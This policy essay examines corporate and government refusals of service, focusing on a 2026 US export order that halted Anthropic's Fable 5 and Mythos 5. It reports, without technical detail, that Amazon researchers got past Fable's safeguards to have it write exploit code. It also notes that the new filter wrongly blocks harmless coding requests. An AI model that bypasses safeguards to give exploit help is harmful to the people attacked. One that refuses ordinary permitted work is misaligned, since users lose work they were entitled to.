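The case for letting companies refuse service starts with freedom of contract. A company can choose its customers unless a law makes it a common carrier, and its employees may reasonably object to helping with surveillance or harassment. A company can also act when the law is slow or absent. No court was about to stop Unit 8200's use of Microsoft's cloud, and someone Kiwi Farms users were threatening couldn't wait for a trial. A duty to serve everyone would replace the company's judgment with the government's, which was the problem in Anthropic's dispute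 with the Pentagon.

The case against infrastructure companies deciding what to refuse is that executives like Prince are unelected, and customers can't check their power and often can't escape it. A company under public pressure may respond to whoever complains loudest, and each refusal invites demands for another, as Volokh warned. An infrastructure company also tends to act bluntly, because it can't delete one threatening post without dropping the whole forum.

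I find the case for refusal convincing when a company has specific evidence that a customer broke a published rule, as Microsoft did. It is much weaker when an executive acts on general discretion and the customer has few other suppliers. An emergency can justify acting before a full hearing, but not skipping the hearing.

### Pressure on banks and insurers

In 2013 the US Department of Justice began an investigation called Operation Choke Point. Fraudulent merchants who take money from people's bank accounts need a bank to process the payments, so the department sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment companies. One bank, Four Oaks in North Carolina, paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud, such as large numbers of returned payments.

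That was ordinary law enforcement against a bank with warning signs in its own records. The controversy came from a list that another agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), had published in 2011. It named types of merchant the agency associated with high risk, including payday lenders and sellers of ammunition, pornography and fireworks. Most of these businesses were legal. Payday lenders complained that banks were closing their accounts to please regulators.

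Accounts differ on how far officials intended this. An internal review cleared the Justice Department's lawyers of targeting lawful lenders, and the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the operation. But the FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and when it settled a lawsuit by payday lenders in 2019, it acknowledged that some employees had not followed its policies. In the meantime, a lender that lost its account had no official decision to appeal. The bank could say it had closed the account to manage risk, and the regulator could say that this was the bank's own choice.

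In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered when persuasion becomes coercion. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. After a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she publicly urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with gun-rights groups. According to the NRA, she also told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring such groups.

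The justices unanimously let the NRA's lawsuit continue. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade companies to stop doing business with it, but they may not threaten to use government power against a company to punish or suppress someone else's speech. To decide whether an official made a threat, which need not be explicit, a court looks at the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

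The ruling in *NRA v. Vullo* has two limits that matter for AI. First, it protects speech, so a payday lender couldn't easily use it, and neither could a security firm whose only complaint is that it can't get attack code. Second, it is hard to get a remedy under it. The court assumed the NRA's account was true because the case was at an early stage, and in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from paying damages.

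### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected organizations could use Mythos. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

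Officials had tried informal pressure first. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes an account by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, in which a trusted partner showed the government a way around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export law when Anthropic refused.

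The Commerce Department uses this kind of letter to tell one company, in confidence and with immediate effect, that it needs an export licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. It had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But the letter gave no details of the weakness. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence.

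The order's legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But the foreigner has to receive the technology itself, and someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or source code. The government could reply that a foreign developer can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay answers that under the same rules, giving a foreigner a finished program isn't such an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

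A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. The department lifted the controls a week later, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

### The government's security case

The best argument for the order is that only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. Anthropic says Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled experts. A broad way around the safeguards would give anyone those abilities, and Anthropic accepts that someone will probably find one eventually. An official who learns of a possible bypass can't spend months writing a regulation, and publishing the details would tell attackers how to repeat it.

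Later tests favoured Anthropic on the facts of this case. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Researchers at the government's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already asked Lutnick to lift the order.

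The test results make it harder to defend an order with no end date that applied to every foreigner. They don't prove that a short pause was unreasonable, because officials didn't have all of them on June 12. The order also took the models away from people using them to defend computer networks, as CEPA, a research group on transatlantic policy, notes. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. That selectiveness and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public delight at the order made it look to critics like a continuation of the Pentagon dispute.

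The order also changed what Anthropic refuses. With the government's involvement, the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A programmer whose request is blocked sees a refusal by Anthropic, although it is partly the result of a government order that is no longer in force.

### Is the voluntary framework a licence?

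Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which created a voluntary arrangement for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it creates no rights enforceable in court.

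On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called bad news. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare), calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, which published a fuller version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Although none of the government's steps creates a licence, a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best model has good reason to treat a request as an order and to wait for approval before it launches.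 Lutnick used similar language when he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

The criticism doesn't come only from the administration's opponents. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the executive order was really establishing an involuntary approval system. The White House denies this, saying in a statement quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order* that it isn't overseeing all new models, because that would chill free speech and innovation. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads the order more favourably, arguing that any workable mandatory system would need a government test of when a model becomes dangerous.

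Conner's description fits what happened in June and July, but it's hard to say whether it fits the finished framework, because the government won't publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text, the names of the partners and the legal basis. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government replied on October 30 that it was withholding all 30 relevant records, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Outsiders know about the framework mostly from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it would limit employees' access to a model during the government's review and require high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model. Companies that the White House didn't invite to its meetings don't know what the framework contains.

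Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published hacking test would help developers train models to pass it, and might help attackers too. But the government could publish who decides, how long a review lasts, what makes someone a trusted partner and how a company can object, without revealing any test questions. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* warns that nothing in the executive order limits how long trusted partners can keep a model to themselves. Leading developers help write the rules and may benefit from them, while smaller companies have no say in them. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly lets its own party's national committee use a new model before an election, but not the other party's.

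*Vullo* would not help much here. OpenAI has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the government and few to sue it. A startup that had to wait twelve days for GPT-5.6 would have to prove that the government's request to OpenAI was a threat intended to suppress speech.

### Users in other countries

*America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (The Spectator Australia, 2026) points out that a researcher in London and a developer in Tokyo lost Fable along with everyone else, although neither could vote for the government that caused the blackout.

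Part of this power comes from where the chips are. A country can inspect a data centre on its own territory or order it to stop serving someone, but will struggle to enforce the same order abroad. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the cloud regions (clusters of connected data centres) where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered AI chips in October 2023.

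| Location | Cloud regions with AI chips | Regions with Nvidia's H100, then the most powerful chip |
|---|---|---|
| China | 27 | 0 |
| United States | 22 | 8 |
| European Union | 11 | 1 |
| Rest of the world | 41 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | 9 |

Only 30 countries had a public cloud region with AI chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues divide the world into three groups. The "Compute North" hosts chips suited to training advanced models, the "Compute South" has older chips better suited to running finished ones, and the "Compute Desert" has no public cloud AI chips. By this reasoning, a country in the South could set conditions on how companies run models on its territory but would have little say over how anyone trains them. A country in the Desert could do neither through its data centres.

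The count is three years old, and companies have built a great deal since. It also leaves out private data centres and Google's own chips, and it counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with tens of thousands. The experts the researchers interviewed thought American regions probably had more chips of each type, so the true concentration may have been greater.

Hosting the chips would not have protected London or Tokyo in June 2026, because the order was addressed to an American company, which had to obey it wherever its servers were. Similarly, Unit 8200's recordings were in the Netherlands, but an American company decided to end the service. A country can gain some independence by building data centres, but it also needs a model that no foreign company or government can switch off. At present that mostly means an open-weight model, and the best ones are Chinese.

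The European Union has another source of power, because American companies want to sell to its large market. This lets it set conditions for companies that serve Europeans, but it can't make a company supply a model that the US government has told the company to withhold.

### Notice and appeal

Most critics of the June order accept that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overturn them. An article in War on the Rocks calls for an institution better insulated from political and corporate pressure, which would apply the same process to every developer. Anthropic wants a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

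A common scale for judging weaknesses would help with that last condition, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a method of bypassing safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the method reported in June would score low on the first point. But the companies writing the scale would benefit from low scores, so a regulator should at least be able to set its own scale.

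American law on film censorship offers a stricter model. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before release only if the censor decided quickly and, to block a film, went to court and bore the burden of proof. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing of model weights should come with free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Under *Freedman*'s rules, the Commerce Department could still have acted within hours, but it would soon have had to show its evidence to a judge, who can review classified material in private.

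Private refusals need a different procedure because there are so many of them, and Europe's Digital Services Act gives some guidance. A host that removes a customer's material or suspends an account must generally explain which law or contract term it relied on. Larger online platforms must also let users complain for free for six months after a decision, involve a person in deciding those complaints, and tell users about independent bodies that can hear a dispute. These rules only partly fit AI, because a cloud company that only hosts files must give customers reasons but doesn't have to run a complaints system, and the Act doesn't clearly cover a model's refusal to answer a question.

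Safeguards for AI could increase with the damage that a mistaken refusal would do:

| What the customer loses | Notice | Review |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | A message that a filter blocked the request, and under which rule | A button to report a mistake, with regular outside checks of a sample |
| A user's account | The rule and a summary of the evidence | A person who did not make the original decision, within days |
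| A deployer's account | A warning and time to suspend the user responsible, except in an emergency | An independent body that can order the provider to restore service |
| A model, by government order | A written order with its legal basis, its reasons and an expiry date, published without dangerous details | A judge, within days |

Anthropic already does part of what the first row suggests. When Fable's filter blocks a request, the company tells the user and passes the request to an older model. A provider can name the rule without revealing which words triggered it, which reduces the risk of teaching criminals how to get round the filter, the usual objection to giving reasons. It can also delay the notice if the police are investigating. Phone companies must answer complaints about blocked calls within 24 hours, which suggests that quick replies are possible on a large scale.

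Informal pressure is the hardest to review because it leaves no decision to appeal. A rule could require companies to record every government request to refuse a customer or delay a model, and to publish it after a fixed time. No such rule applied when GPT-5.6 was delayed. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government's part in the delay became public through media leaks, which OpenAI then confirmed.
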